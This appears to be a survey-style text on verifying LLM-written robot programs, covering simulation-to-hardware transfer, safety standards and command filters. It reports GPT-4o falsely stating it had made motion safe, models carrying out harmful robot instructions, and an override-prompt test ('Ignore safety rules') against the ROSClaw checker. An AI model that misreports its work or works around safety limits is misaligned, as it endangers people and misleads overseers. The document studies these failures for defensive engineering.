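Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, built such checks into a tool for people who are not robot programmers. GPT-4o writes a program for a small arm, the UR3e, and a simulated run produces a trace with the joint angles, the positions of the arm's links, the distances between links and the time. Five checks, called critics, then each return "OK", "Warning" or "Error":

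- *Space usage* measures how much of the workspace the arm sweeps through.
- *Collision* measures the distance from the gripper to each object.
- *Joint speed* measures how fast each link moves.
- *End-effector pose* looks for "spearing", in which the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point.
- *Pinch point* looks for links that come close enough together to trap a hand.

The speed check divides the distance a link moves between consecutive states by the time between them, then compares the result with two thresholds. If the bottle program's hand moves 5 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, its speed is 1 metre per second. That is exactly the recommended maximum in RoboCritics, and the check warns only above it, so this swing would get an "OK". The collision check measures only from the gripper, so it would miss a forearm hitting the table.

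When a check finds a problem, the user can press a button that sends the explanation to the model, which revises the program. Kim and colleagues compared this with putting the same rules in the prompt and asking the model to review its own code. Over three tasks, programs averaged 7.7 points out of 10 with the external checks and 6.3 with the rules in the prompt. Without the external checks, the model often wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety when the motion was still unsafe.

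That comparison is slightly uneven because the model stopped after 2.3 attempts on average when it reviewed its own code, but used all five attempts with the external checks. Neither method reliably fixed pinch points.

Eighteen people then used the tool, half of them without the critics. The group with critics scored higher than the group without them on a recycling task (6.8 against 5.6) and a sorting task (6.7 against 5.4). It also scored higher on a breakfast task (5.6 against 3.9), but scores varied too much for a clear result. The same five critics guided the repairs and calculated these scores, so the study shows that people can use the warnings to raise their scores. It is weaker evidence that the programs became safer in ways the critics do not measure.

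### What happens between the recorded positions

RoboCritics checks the arm one state at a time, so, like the earlier check on the robot's distance from obstacles, it can miss a violation between states. If the states are 0.1 seconds apart, the hand in the bottle program moves 10 centimetres from one to the next. Suppose the fingertips come closest to the table edge, 4 centimetres away, halfway between two states. In each of those states, the fingertips are 5 centimetres along the path from that closest point, so their distance from the edge is √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4 centimetres. The test therefore gives a margin of +1.4 centimetres when the true margin is −1.

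More frequent samples make the gaps smaller but never remove them. *Reachability certification* instead calculates a region that must contain the arm throughout a time interval, and checks that the whole region is clear. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LARC*, describe a method that does this for a path that a planner has already produced:

1. It encloses each link of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends.
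2. It places the capsules where the links will be at the midpoint of the interval.
3. It enlarges each capsule by the furthest that any point on it could move in half the interval.
4. If every enlarged capsule is more than 10 millimetres from every obstacle, the interval passes.
5. Otherwise it splits the interval in half and tests each half, up to nine levels deep. If any piece at the last level still fails, the path gets no certificate.

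The enlargement for a link is:

b = h × (a₁ω₁ + a₂ω₂ + …)

Here h is half the length of the interval. For each joint between the base and the link, ω is the joint's top speed during the interval, and a is an upper limit on the distance from the joint's axis to any point on the capsule. Summing over the joints gives the worst case, in which they all move a point on the capsule in the same direction.

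The calculation for the fingertips in the example is simpler if they are treated as a single point with a top speed of 1 metre per second. Over the 0.1-second interval, the point's possible positions lie within a ball with a radius of 5 centimetres. The edge is only 4 centimetres from the ball's centre, so the test is inconclusive. Splitting the interval in half gives two balls, each with a radius of 2.5 centimetres and a centre about 4.7 centimetres from the edge. That leaves 2.2 centimetres of clearance, more than the required 10 millimetres, so both halves pass. If the required clearance were 5 centimetres, no amount of splitting would produce a certificate, which is correct because the path comes within 4 centimetres of the edge.

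Feng and colleagues tested LARC on 160 simulated paths for a six-joint arm. A planner produced half of them, and the other half went straight from start to goal, ignoring obstacles. A standard collision checker examined 158,051 sampled states and found collisions on 21 paths. LARC certified none of those 21. It certified 112 of the other 139 paths and rejected 27 (19.4%).

Zero false certificates in 21 cases would still allow a false-certificate rate of up to 13%, by the formula for a clean record. The proof is the stronger argument, since it rules out false certificates if its assumptions hold. The experiment mainly tests whether the capsules and the software meet those assumptions.

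Some of the 27 rejections may also have been right. The comparison checked only for contact, whereas LARC requires 10 millimetres of clearance, and it sampled the motion only 250 times per second. But 22 of the rejected paths came from the planner, which had tried to avoid the obstacles. A robot that ran only the paths LARC accepted would have had to find another path or stay still in more than a quarter of those cases.

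The median time per path was 81.8 milliseconds, compared with 801.4 milliseconds for testing all 512 of the shortest intervals. Both methods gave the same result for every path. The speed matters for the bottle program because its path depends on where the camera detects the bottle, so the path can't be certified until the program is running.

### SafeGate: checking the command and the plan

LARC deals only with the arm's distance from obstacles. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which covers a wider range of hazards in less geometric detail.

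SafeGate uses a language model to list the hazards in a command, based on information about the task, the surroundings and the user. It matches each hazard to a human-written template, then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask for more information. For example, it rejects a command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, and asks a question if a critical fact is missing.

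For an authorised command, the templates supply a *contract* with three kinds of condition. An *invariant* must hold in every state, a *guard* must hold before a particular action, and an *abort condition* must never become true. For the bottle program, an invented contract might contain:

- Invariant: the robot is never within 0.5 metres of a person while it holds something hot or sharp.
- Guard: before `drive_to`, the arm is folded.
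- Abort condition: a person is within 0.3 metres of the robot before the handover.

SafeGate then steps through the plan symbolically, starting from a description of the scene and updating it after each action. It checks the conditions with Z3, a solver for logical formulas. If the description records whether the arm is folded, the second `drive_to` fails its guard because the program has just lifted the bottle with the arm stretched out. The planner then gets a limited number of chances to repair the plan before SafeGate rejects it. The contract also applies while the robot moves.

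The swing past the table edge is harder to catch this way. The states that Obi and colleagues describe include the robot's location, the object it holds and its distance from people, but not the arm's path or speed, so a solver can't prove anything about either.

On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe ones and blocked 6 of the 83 safe ones. GPT-4o on its own also authorised no unsafe commands, but blocked 40 safe ones. Two earlier systems that check constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. When a command was ambiguous, the right response was to ask a question, which SafeGate did in 28.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 91.3%.

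These results cover only the decision about the command, which comes before any contract or solver is used. Obi and colleagues report that the later stages worked on a real robot, but give no success or error rates for them. There is therefore much less evidence for the proofs than for the command gate.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about the bottle program's motion would depend on at least three things.

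The map has to be right. LARC assumes that obstacles are stationary boxes. If the real table is 5 centimetres closer to the path than the map shows, the hand can hit the edge even on a certified path. VeBot's map checks have the same weakness.

LARC also needs an accurate model of the robot. It assumes that its capsules contain the whole arm and that the arm follows the planned path exactly. It does not check whether the arm hits itself. The capsules do not cover what the arm carries, so a bottle that sticks out below the fingers could strike the table on the way back.

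Finally, the specification has to describe what people want. Li and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. A planner could solve 94.4% of the translations, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original description, so most valid plans would have solved the wrong problem.

*SAGE* (2026) found a similar division. Across four language models and 38 tasks, its symbolic check blocked 206 actions whose preconditions did not hold, such as putting something into a closed container. On a separate benchmark, the check made more plans valid but did not make them any better at achieving the intended goal.

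The case for formal checks is strongest for limits that stay the same from task to task. Li and colleagues note that workspace bounds and speed limits are easier to specify than the intent of a new instruction. A developer can write such a limit once, test it carefully and apply it to every generated program. A proof then covers every moment of the motion, including any that 300 test runs might miss. Formal checks can also identify impossible requests. Li and colleagues describe another experiment in which a robot received 52 navigation commands, 12 of which no route could satisfy. A planner with formal guarantees stopped at those 12, whereas Code as Policies did not identify them as impossible.

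One objection is that a check rejecting a fifth of the apparently clear paths will sometimes stop useful work. A more serious objection is that a certificate can make people trust a program more than its assumptions justify. A clearance proof and a speed limit seem worth having for the table edge, because both requirements are short and somebody can measure the table. But neither covers a hazard that nobody wrote down. If the bottle is open and the specification has no limit on tilt, the robot can keep its distance from the table, move slowly and still pour water over the person sitting there.

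## From passing in simulation to working on the real robot

A simulator leaves some things out and gets others slightly wrong. Any of these differences can hide a fault, so a program can pass every simulated test and still fail on the physical robot.

### Where simulation and hardware differ

Contact and friction matter most when the robot grasps something. Suppose the bottle weighs 0.5 kilograms, so gravity pulls it down with about 4.9 newtons, and each of the two fingers presses on it with 10 newtons. Friction can then support up to 2 × μ × 10 newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and bottle. At μ = 0.5 the limit is 10 newtons and the grip holds. If the bottle is wet and μ is only 0.2, the limit is 4 newtons and the bottle slides out. The bottle program would miss this failure because it ignores the result of `close_gripper` and never checks whether the hand still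 holds the bottle after lifting. Tests in a simulator with μ fixed at 0.5 would not expose that flaw.

Simulated cameras usually produce cleaner images than real ones. A shiny bottle can leave a hole in a real depth image, and the detector may then report a point on the wall behind the bottle. The bottle program accepts any position it gets, so it would send the arm towards the wall.

Even with a perfect image, a program needs *calibration*, the measurement of the camera's position and angle relative to the robot. In a simulator, the program often has these values exactly right. If a real camera is tilted one degree further than the program assumes, the program misplaces a bottle 0.80 metres away by about 1.4 centimetres. In *ModuLoop*, Yoon, Lee and Sim (2025) had GPT-4o, now an old model, write programs to calibrate a camera against a small robot arm. The programs written in the style of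 Code as Policies, with ready-made calibration functions, were wrong by 3.8 centimetres on average. The camera can also move after calibration. The survey by Li and colleagues reports that in the SEAR experiments, success with code fell to 9% when the scene camera moved, compared with 69% for a neural network.

Many simulators pause while the program computes, but a real robot keeps moving, so tests in these simulators miss two kinds of timing fault. First, if the base drives at 0.5 metres per second and detection takes 0.2 seconds, the bottle's position relative to the robot is 10 centimetres out of date by the time the program receives it. Second, a busy computer can miss the deadline for the next motor command, and the arm then stops or continues with an old one.

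A real arm's motors have limits on force, speed and joint angle, which the simulated arm may lack or the program may not account for. An early motion routine in Sun and colleagues' programs returned joint angles outside the real arm's limits and swung the arm backwards. The bottle program requests a speed of one metre per second, but a real arm may be unable to move a full bottle that fast, so the hand would lag behind its target.

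Some programs tested in simulation read exact object positions that no real sensor supplies, so the tests don't check their detection code. Embodied First Exam reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks when it could read the simulator's full state, but 30% of the same tasks when it had only the robot's sensors. The first setting also allowed unlimited resets, so exact positions explain only part of the difference.

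Finally, the simulated room contains only what somebody put there. If nobody modelled a person, a glass door or the arm's own cable, the program cannot hit it in any simulated run. Even with perfect physics, a simulation without people would not reveal that the program lacks a rule for slowing down near them.

### A 4-centimetre margin and a 5-centimetre error

The example of the robot driving past furniture shows how such errors add up. The robot had to stay more than 0.3 metres from obstacles, and its smallest recorded distance was 0.34 metres, a margin of 0.04 metres. The simulator calculated those distances from the robot's exact position, but a real robot has to estimate its position. If that estimate were wrong by 0.05 metres, the error would be larger than the margin.

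If the robot keeps its estimated position on the same path, its true position may be up to 0.05 metres closer to the obstacle. The distance could then be 0.34 − 0.05 = 0.29 metres and the margin −0.01 metres, so the real robot could still commit a violation despite the pass in simulation.

The robot's own log might not show the violation either. If the robot calculates each logged distance from a map and its estimated position, the log will still show 0.34 metres. Finding the error would take an independent measurement, such as one from a ceiling camera.

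The simulated margin also has to allow for other errors. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot can move 0.01 metres between samples taken 0.02 seconds apart, and a 0.1-second delay in reacting adds 0.05 metres. With the 0.05-metre localisation error included, the margin would have to exceed 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.11 metres. Adding allowances in this way works only for errors with a known upper limit, and a robot that mistakes one corridor for another can be wrong by several metres.

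### What happened on real robots

Few studies have run the same generated program in simulation and on hardware. Sun and colleagues did so for eight tasks, with ten simulated and ten real trials per task. They rebuilt every scene in simulation from one demonstration by a person steering the robot remotely. A coding agent developed the programs in simulation, and the researchers froze them before the real trials.

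| Task | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Apple into bowl | 10 | 9 |
| Red cup into box | 10 | 9 |
| Black spoon onto plate | 10 | 8 |
| Yellow cup into blue cup | 10 | 8 |
| Open a drawer | 10 | 9 |
| Yellow block into bowl | 10 | 9 |
| Sort a block using both arms | 7 | 6 |
| Sweep a block into a dustpan | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 72 of 80 | 62 of 80 |

The success rate fell from 90% in simulation to 77.5% on the robot. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the drop is about 1 to 24 percentage points. Each task had one or two fewer successes on the robot, and the two hardest tasks in simulation were also the hardest on the robot.

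On six tasks, the programs passed all 60 runs in simulation, which puts an upper bound of 4.9% on their simulated failure rate. The same programs failed 8 of 60 real trials, or 13%.

Sun and colleagues sorted the 18 real failures by the first step that went wrong. Six began with perception errors, when reflections or overlapping objects made the software miss an object or confuse it with another. Eight happened during contact, mostly because the brush lost the block or the block slipped as it passed between the arms. In the other four, sensing errors made the program judge a step complete too early or too late.

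The experiment measured how much success changed for these tasks and object arrangements, but it can't separate the effect of the simulator's errors from that of overfitting, because the agent had developed the programs in the same rebuilt scenes. The 90% success rate in simulation might also have fallen with new object arrangements.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic RSR*, tested 18 tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting glue in a pen holder, on two kinds of robot arm. Their system completed 10 tasks in simulation and 8 of those on the robot. The comparison is paired because it follows each task from simulation to the robot. But with only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the share that transfers is 49% to 94%.

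The 8 of 10 result also reflects the role of a coding agent, which looked at new images during the robot runs and could retry, change steps or recover from a failure. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the program would have succeeded without the agent.

For comparison, the study reports a success rate for Code as Policies of 50.0% in simulation and 25.6% on hardware, a ratio of 51.1%. This ratio is not the share of simulated successes that transferred, because the hardware scenarios did not fully match the simulated tasks and the hardware figure is an average over recorded attempts.

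Even if the tasks were identical in simulation and on hardware, a ratio of total successes would not show which ones transferred. Instruct2Act, another code-writing system in the comparison, succeeded on 7 of 18 tasks in simulation and 5 of 18 on hardware, a ratio of 71.4%. The totals would be the same if all five hardware successes were among the 11 tasks that failed in simulation, in which case no simulated success would have transferred.

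*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes ACE-CaP-0, whose frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 real trials across eight tasks. The coding agent had tested programs on the robot during development, so this result doesn't measure how well passing in simulation predicts success on the real robot.

### Sixteen emergency stops

The clearest failure comes from robotic endoscopy. Before the failure, *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used *offline replay* rather than simulation. In offline replay, a controller receives recorded images and software examines the commands it would have sent.

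The task was to steer a motorised endoscope through a 10-millimetre opening in a silicone model. The researchers had recordings of two other tasks, following a target and navigating a model colon. They suggested aligning the tip before advancing, and a coding agent looked for support in the recordings. The average forward command was 16.7 motor units in the quarter of the navigation frames with the least bending, and below 0.6 in every other quarter.

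The agent therefore combined a steering network with a simple rule that sends a forward command of 16.7 units after four low-bending predictions in a row. In replay, the rule allowed forward motion more often when the tip was well aligned, as intended.

On the physical endoscope, the controller failed all 16 attempts, and the operator had to use the emergency stop every time. The first lunge typically came 0.15 seconds into the attempt. The controller had no rule for stopping on contact.

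Replay could not expose this because the next image comes from the recording, whatever the controller does. On hardware, each command changes the next image. A forward jump can put the endoscope in a position that does not appear in the recordings. A physics simulator would at least have moved the simulated tip, though it might still have modelled the contact incorrectly.

The recordings also made it easy to score well. Ng and colleagues tried a diagnostic that ignored the images and repeated the previous recorded action. It had a lower error than the agent's best image-based controller, because recorded motion changes little from one moment to the next.

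The sixteen failures are strong evidence against this controller, whose success rate has a 95% interval of 0% to 19.4%. They don't show how often replay is wrong, because they come from one controller on one task. The case shows that a controller can implement a hypothesis supported by the data, as designed, and still fail within a fraction of a second on hardware.

### Why more simulation does not close the gap

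A bound relates the failure rate in simulation to the failure rate on the real robot. Let p_sim be the probability that a simulated run fails the pass criterion, and p_real the probability that a real run does. Each run produces an execution trace. For any set A of possible traces, let P(A) be the probability that a simulated trace is in A, and Q(A) the probability that a real one is.

The *total variation distance* d is the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) for any set A. The traces that fail the criterion form one such set, F. The difference for F can't be larger than the largest difference, so:

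Q(F) − P(F) ≤ d

Since Q(F) is p_real and P(F) is p_sim, this gives:

p_real ≤ p_sim + d

Suppose the bottle program has only three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| The first grip holds | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| The bottle slips a little but stays in the hand | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| The bottle falls | 0.01 | 0.12 |

For a list of separate outcomes, d is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (0.15 + 0.04 + 0.11) / 2 = 0.15. The real failure rate is therefore at most 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16 under the bound, and its actual value is 0.12.

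More simulated runs give a better estimate of p_sim but don't change d, which depends on how the simulator and the robot behave. If d is 0.15, 300 simulated runs without a failure would put an upper bound of about 16% on the real failure rate, and 30,000 such runs would lower that bound only to 15.01%.

Leaving something out of the simulation can also weaken the bound. If a person walks through the room in 5% of real runs but never in simulation, and the trace records people, then d is at least 0.05 no matter how accurate the friction values are.

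Nobody can calculate d from simulation alone. If traces are so detailed that they include every pixel of camera noise, simulated and real traces may never match, so d is close to 1 and the bound is useless. A coarser trace, such as the bottle's final position, gives a smaller d, but estimating it still requires real runs. In Sun and colleagues' results, the failure rates differ by 22.5% − 10% = 12.5 percentage points. Taken at face value, this means d is at least 0.125 for their mix of tasks.

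### Ways to narrow the gap

A common approach, called *domain randomisation*, is to vary physical parameters whose exact values are unknown. In the friction example, the grip fails when μ is below 0.245. If the simulator draws μ uniformly from 0.15 to 0.60 for each episode, the robot drops the bottle in about 21% of episodes, which reveals the weak grip. The 21% depends on the chosen range, so it is not an estimate of the real failure rate. Randomisation also can't vary anything the simulator doesn't model.

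Agentic RSR introduces this difficulty in stages. At first, the agent is allowed to use exact object positions to work out the steps of the task. It then has to find the objects with the simulated camera. In the last stage, the simulator also varies the objects' positions, the camera's calibration and how the arm carries out commands.

Another approach is to rebuild the real scene in simulation. Agentic RSR does this from a video of the workspace. Depth estimated from the video has no reliable scale, so the software finds the robot in the images and uses its known dimensions to set the scale. A coding agent then builds the scene, and a separate program compares it with four views from the video.

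All 18 scenes passed, with an average depth error of 8 centimetres. That error is relative to depths estimated from the same video rather than independent measurements. In an earlier version of the system, the centres of 42 measured objects were off by an average of 8.7 centimetres. A program that reused positions from such a scene would often miss the bottle, so the agent has to locate everything again on the real robot.

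A scene can look right even when its geometry or physics is wrong. When Li, Feng and colleagues removed the initial calibration from that earlier version, the colour error barely changed, but the depth error rose from 10.6 to 25.8 centimetres and only 3 of 18 scenes passed. Friction and weight are even harder to estimate from a video, and the system treats its values for them as guesses.

Real trials can correct the simulator. Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, had a coding agent build a library of perception and control functions in simulation, then improve it with five real trials per task. Each round has five steps:

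1. A language model writes a program using the library, and the robot runs it once.
2. The same program runs in simulation, and the agent adjusts the simulator until it reproduces the behaviour that mattered.
3. The agent proposes several explanations for what should change.
4. It writes a different repair for each explanation.
5. The corrected simulator tests the repairs, and the agent chooses one or keeps the current library for the next real trial.

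After about ten minutes of robot time per task, SimEX succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials: 10 of 10 at putting plates in a tote, 8 of 10 at folding a towel and 8 of 10 at scanning barcodes. A method that learned only in simulation succeeded in 2 of 30. Because SimEX writes a new program for each run, its success rate measures the library and the model together rather than one fixed program.

The researchers also replaced the robot with a second simulator, which let them repeat the comparison many more times. On barcode scanning, the library's success rate started near zero, even though only the simulator had changed. After five trials of adaptation, the system succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 58% when it had no simulator to test repairs between trials.

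This approach can reduce d because it uses data from real runs, but it corrects only for what went wrong in those five trials. If the floor was dry in all five, the correction adds no information about wet floors.

A narrower use of simulation is to check first which positions the arm can reach. In ModuLoop, a language model proposes positions for the hand to visit during calibration. Software discards those with no solution for the joint angles, and a simulator labels the rest as reachable, unreachable or a collision. The labels go back to the model, which proposes more until there are enough reachable positions.

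Yoon and colleagues report that 56.67% of positions were correct when they came from the arm's geometry alone, 83.33% when the real robot also checked the joint angles, and 100% with the simulator. These percentages would fit 17, 25 and 30 correct positions out of 30, and 30 positions are too few to show that the simulator is always right.

A check that the robot can reach the positions would not catch an inaccurate calibration. The complete system produced a program that ran in 96.67% of cases and a calibration accurate to 2 centimetres in 86.67%. The median calibration error was 1.2 centimetres but the mean was 17 centimetres, which suggests that a few calibrations were badly wrong.

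### Ranking programs is easier than showing that one is safe

Developers often use simulation to choose between controllers, and this can work well. The survey by Li and colleagues describes RoboWorld, a learned video simulator whose scores for eight controllers correlated at 0.989 with the controllers' scores on real robots. Most of this evidence is about neural networks, but the reasoning also applies to generated programs.

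A high correlation means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together, but the scores themselves can still be far apart. Suppose three programs fail 1%, 2% and 5% of the time in simulation, and 10%, 20% and 50% of the time on the robot. The correlation is 1, and the best program in simulation is also the best on the robot, but it fails ten times as often there as it did in simulation.

Simulators can overestimate or underestimate how well a controller performs. One video simulator in the survey tracked the relative performance of controllers well but underestimated their success. In another study, a careful reconstruction of a two-armed robot's workspace reduced the average error in the scores from 17.5 to 7 percentage points. An error of 7 points may be acceptable when choosing between programs that succeed 50% and 80% of the time, but it is far too large to support a claim that a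 collision happens less than once in a thousand runs.

A simulator can't even rank programs on a danger it leaves out. If it includes no people, every program will record zero collisions with people.

Repeating a few simulated runs on the real robot can correct a simulated failure rate. Suppose 4% of 1,000 simulated runs fail, and a tester repeats 20 of them on the robot from the same starting states. If 1 of those 20 fails in simulation and 4 fail on the robot, adding the difference of 15 percentage points to the original 4% gives a corrected estimate of 19%. SureSim, a method described in the survey, combines simulated runs with paired real trials to calculate a confidence interval for real performance. It helps more when each simulated outcome is a good predictor of the real one. When the two were only weakly related, adding simulated runs made the estimate no more precise than using the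 real trials alone.

Even with a good simulator, rare harm is hard to detect. If the robot hits someone once in a thousand runs, there is a 98% chance that 20 paired trials will show no collision, and the correction will then be zero.

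## First runs on hardware, and limits the program cannot override

A generated program that has passed every earlier check can still send a wrong command to a real motor. Li and colleagues describe an evaluation in which a frontier model steered a robot arm's hand directly. The researchers stopped the real-robot tests after unsafe actions damaged hardware. The first commands should therefore run where a mistake can do little harm, under limits that the program cannot override.

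### A first run in four stages

| Stage | What it can reveal that simulation could not | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller connected, motors off | Errors in the real camera's calibration, late messages, commands the controller refuses | A target disagrees with a measured position |
| 2. Reduced speed, a person holding an enabling device | Joints that turn the wrong way, snagged cables, obstacles missing from the map | The robot moves in an unexpected direction or touches something it shouldn't |
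| 3. The whole task at reduced speed, nobody within reach | Slipping objects, missed detections, faults that build up over repetitions | The program carries on after a failed step |
| 4. Normal speed, nobody within reach | Overshoot, lag, swinging loads, the true braking distance | The robot takes longer or further to stop than the safety calculation assumes |

The first stage can expose the bottle program's coordinate error. The tester puts a bottle at a measured position in front of the real camera and logs the first arm target without moving the arm. If the bottle is 0.90 metres ahead of the base and the target is 0.05 metres ahead, something is wrong. Calls that wait for the robot to move never finish while the motors are off, so the tester has to run them one at a time or use a stand-in that reports that the robot has arrived.

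In the second stage, a person holds an *enabling device*, typically a switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so letting go and squeezing hard both stop it. If the person takes half a second to notice a problem and let go, the robot's hand travels 50 centimetres before it starts braking at 1 metre per second, but 12.5 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second. The bottle program sets the speed of every arm movement to 1 metre per second, so the robot's controller has to enforce the lower speed.

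A person can still be too slow to intervene. The endoscope in Ng and colleagues' experiment typically lunged 0.15 seconds into an attempt. Its failures were useful afterwards, though. Li and colleagues report that a coding agent given human-labelled results from physical trials raised successful insertions from 2 to 17 out of 21 over four versions.

The third stage needs several repetitions with the bottle in different positions, including a run with no bottle on the table. The fourth matters because a full bottle and a stretched arm behave differently at high speed than at low speed. After a repair at any stage, testing should restart from the first stage, since the new version has never run on the robot.

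Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, used a similar progression to test DroneServer, software that passes commands from a language model to a drone. They tested single functions, then the server with simulated autopilots, then whole simulated missions. Real quadcopters flew only inside netted cages, with a 3-metre ceiling, a speed limit of 2 metres per second and a safety pilot holding a radio kill switch. Of the 27 scored real flights, 25 passed, but these results don't show how the system would perform outside a cage.

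### Why safety functions have to be separate

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a *safety function* as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. One example is a *protective stop*, which halts the robot when, for example, a scanner detects that a person is too close. Another is a monitor that stops the arm if it exceeds a speed limit.

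A line in the bottle program that slows the arm near people might help, but nobody should rely on it. The next version of the program may leave it out, and a crash or an endless loop may keep it from running. A safety function has to work in all these cases, so it needs its own sensors, its own logic, and a way to stop the motors that doesn't depend on the program.

A model's tendency to refuse harmful instructions is no substitute for these limits either. Li and colleagues cite simulated tests in which seven frontier models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions given as text requests, but 25% when writing programs in the style of Code as Policies. In another test, GPT-6 Astra declined 15 hazardous instructions when asked about them beforehand. When it was setting the joint targets of a real arm, it refused none of them and carried out the harmful action in 4 of 15 trials.

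Engineers rate the reliability of a safety function by its *performance level*, which ISO 13849-1 defines on a scale from a (the lowest) to e. Level b means fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average. Showing this for a generated program by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours (34 years) without a dangerous failure, by the 3/n rule for clean records. For a safety function, engineers can instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of its components and how well the circuit detects its own faults. This is feasible because the function is small and seldom changes.

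### How far away a person has to be

One such function, *speed and separation monitoring*, slows or stops the robot before a person can reach it. The required distance has to cover how far both of them move before the robot has stopped:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_b) + v_r × t_r + d_b + u

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the system's reaction time, t_b is the braking time, d_b is the braking distance, and u is an allowance for measurement errors.

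Suppose a person walks towards the bottle robot at 1.6 metres per second, a common design value, while the hand moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres, and the sensors can be wrong by 0.10 metres:

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.99 metres

The robot must therefore start braking when the person is still about a metre away. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same braking force, the distance falls to 0.41 metres. A full calculation would also allow for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them.

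Reaction time has a large effect on the distance. In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, the median time per turn ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the language model. If the bottle robot needed a model's decision before it could brake, the distance would grow to 2.3 metres for the fastest model and 8.8 metres for the slowest. Even these distances would not be safe, because half of the turns take longer than the median, with no upper limit.

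### What the robot standards cover

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the current edition in two parts. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and covers the robot itself, which ISO describes as an incomplete machine. It includes requirements for emergency and protective stops, enabling devices, speed monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. Part 2 covers the finished application or robot cell, including its integration, commissioning and operation.

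ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that the robot needs a mode selector that locks in each position, or another way to restrict access, such as a code. The standard sets separate requirements for automatic, reduced-speed manual and high-speed manual operation. Earlier editions capped reduced speed at 250 millimetres per second, the speed in the example above.

The 2025 edition also divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, safety functions on the lower-risk class usually need performance level b, while most industrial robots are in the higher-risk class and must meet stricter requirements. Part 2 now contains the rules for people and robots working together, formerly in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. They include separation monitoring and *power and force limiting*, which allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below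 limits that depend on the part of the body.

ISO 10218-1 excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. It therefore does not cover a robot that fetches bottles in a home, although the same engineering methods apply.

### The EU Machinery Regulation, and changes to the program

The European Union's machinery regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions as part of a risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard. Letting a coding agent rewrite the safety controller's settings would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

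If a machine has to run with a guard open, the regulation requires a mode that allows hazardous functions only under reduced risk and only while someone holds a control. The second stage of the first run follows the same principle.

A new application program does not automatically require a new risk assessment. Under the regulation, a physical or digital change is a *substantial modification* only if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

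A program that moves the bottle by another route, within the same workspace and speed limit, would probably not meet the legal definition, but one that carries boiling water past people might. Even if the change does not meet the definition, somebody still has to compare each new program with the conditions assumed in the risk assessment.

That comparison becomes impractical if a model writes a new program for every instruction. The alternative is to assess the worst that any program could do within fixed limits on speed, force, workspace, tools and loads. The assessment stays valid for a new program as long as the program cannot change those limits and the task introduces no new hazard, such as a knife.

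The regulation also requires that machines with "self-evolving behaviour" not act outside their defined task and movement space. It is unsettled whether a robot counts as one because a language model keeps rewriting its programs. The regulation exempts machines specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but a standard commercial arm would not obviously qualify just because a laboratory bought it.

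EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. The requirements cover AI that performs a safety function, which is another reason not to use generated programs for safety functions.

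### A speed cap and a list of permitted commands

Software that is not a certified safety function can also limit a program. VeBot's map checks and LARC's clearance proofs do this before a motion starts, while other software checks commands on their way to the robot. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) puts such a checker between a language-model agent and ROS 2. The agent sends single commands and does not write a program, but the same checker could also check commands from a program.

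ROSClaw limits a wheeled TurtleBot3 to a speed of 1 metre per second and a turning rate of 1.5 radians per second. The agent may publish speed commands, send navigation goals and read the sensors, but may not call services or change parameters. Without this list of permitted interfaces, an agent could get round the speed cap by sending commands on another topic. ROSClaw logs each blocked command and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else.

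Cardenas and colleagues gave four models ten prompts such as "Ignore safety rules", ten times each. The share of attempts with at least one blocked command was 9% for GPT-5.2, 14% for Claude Opus 4.6, 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% for Llama 4 Maverick.

The ROSClaw paper reports that the system intercepted 100% of the commands that broke its rules. However, the automatic scoring counts a violation only when the checker blocks a command, so it would miss any dangerous command the checker wrongly allowed. The result shows that the checker applied its own rules, which don't cover collisions or workspace limits. The speed cap covers only direct speed commands, and when the agent sends a navigation goal, the navigation software chooses the speed.

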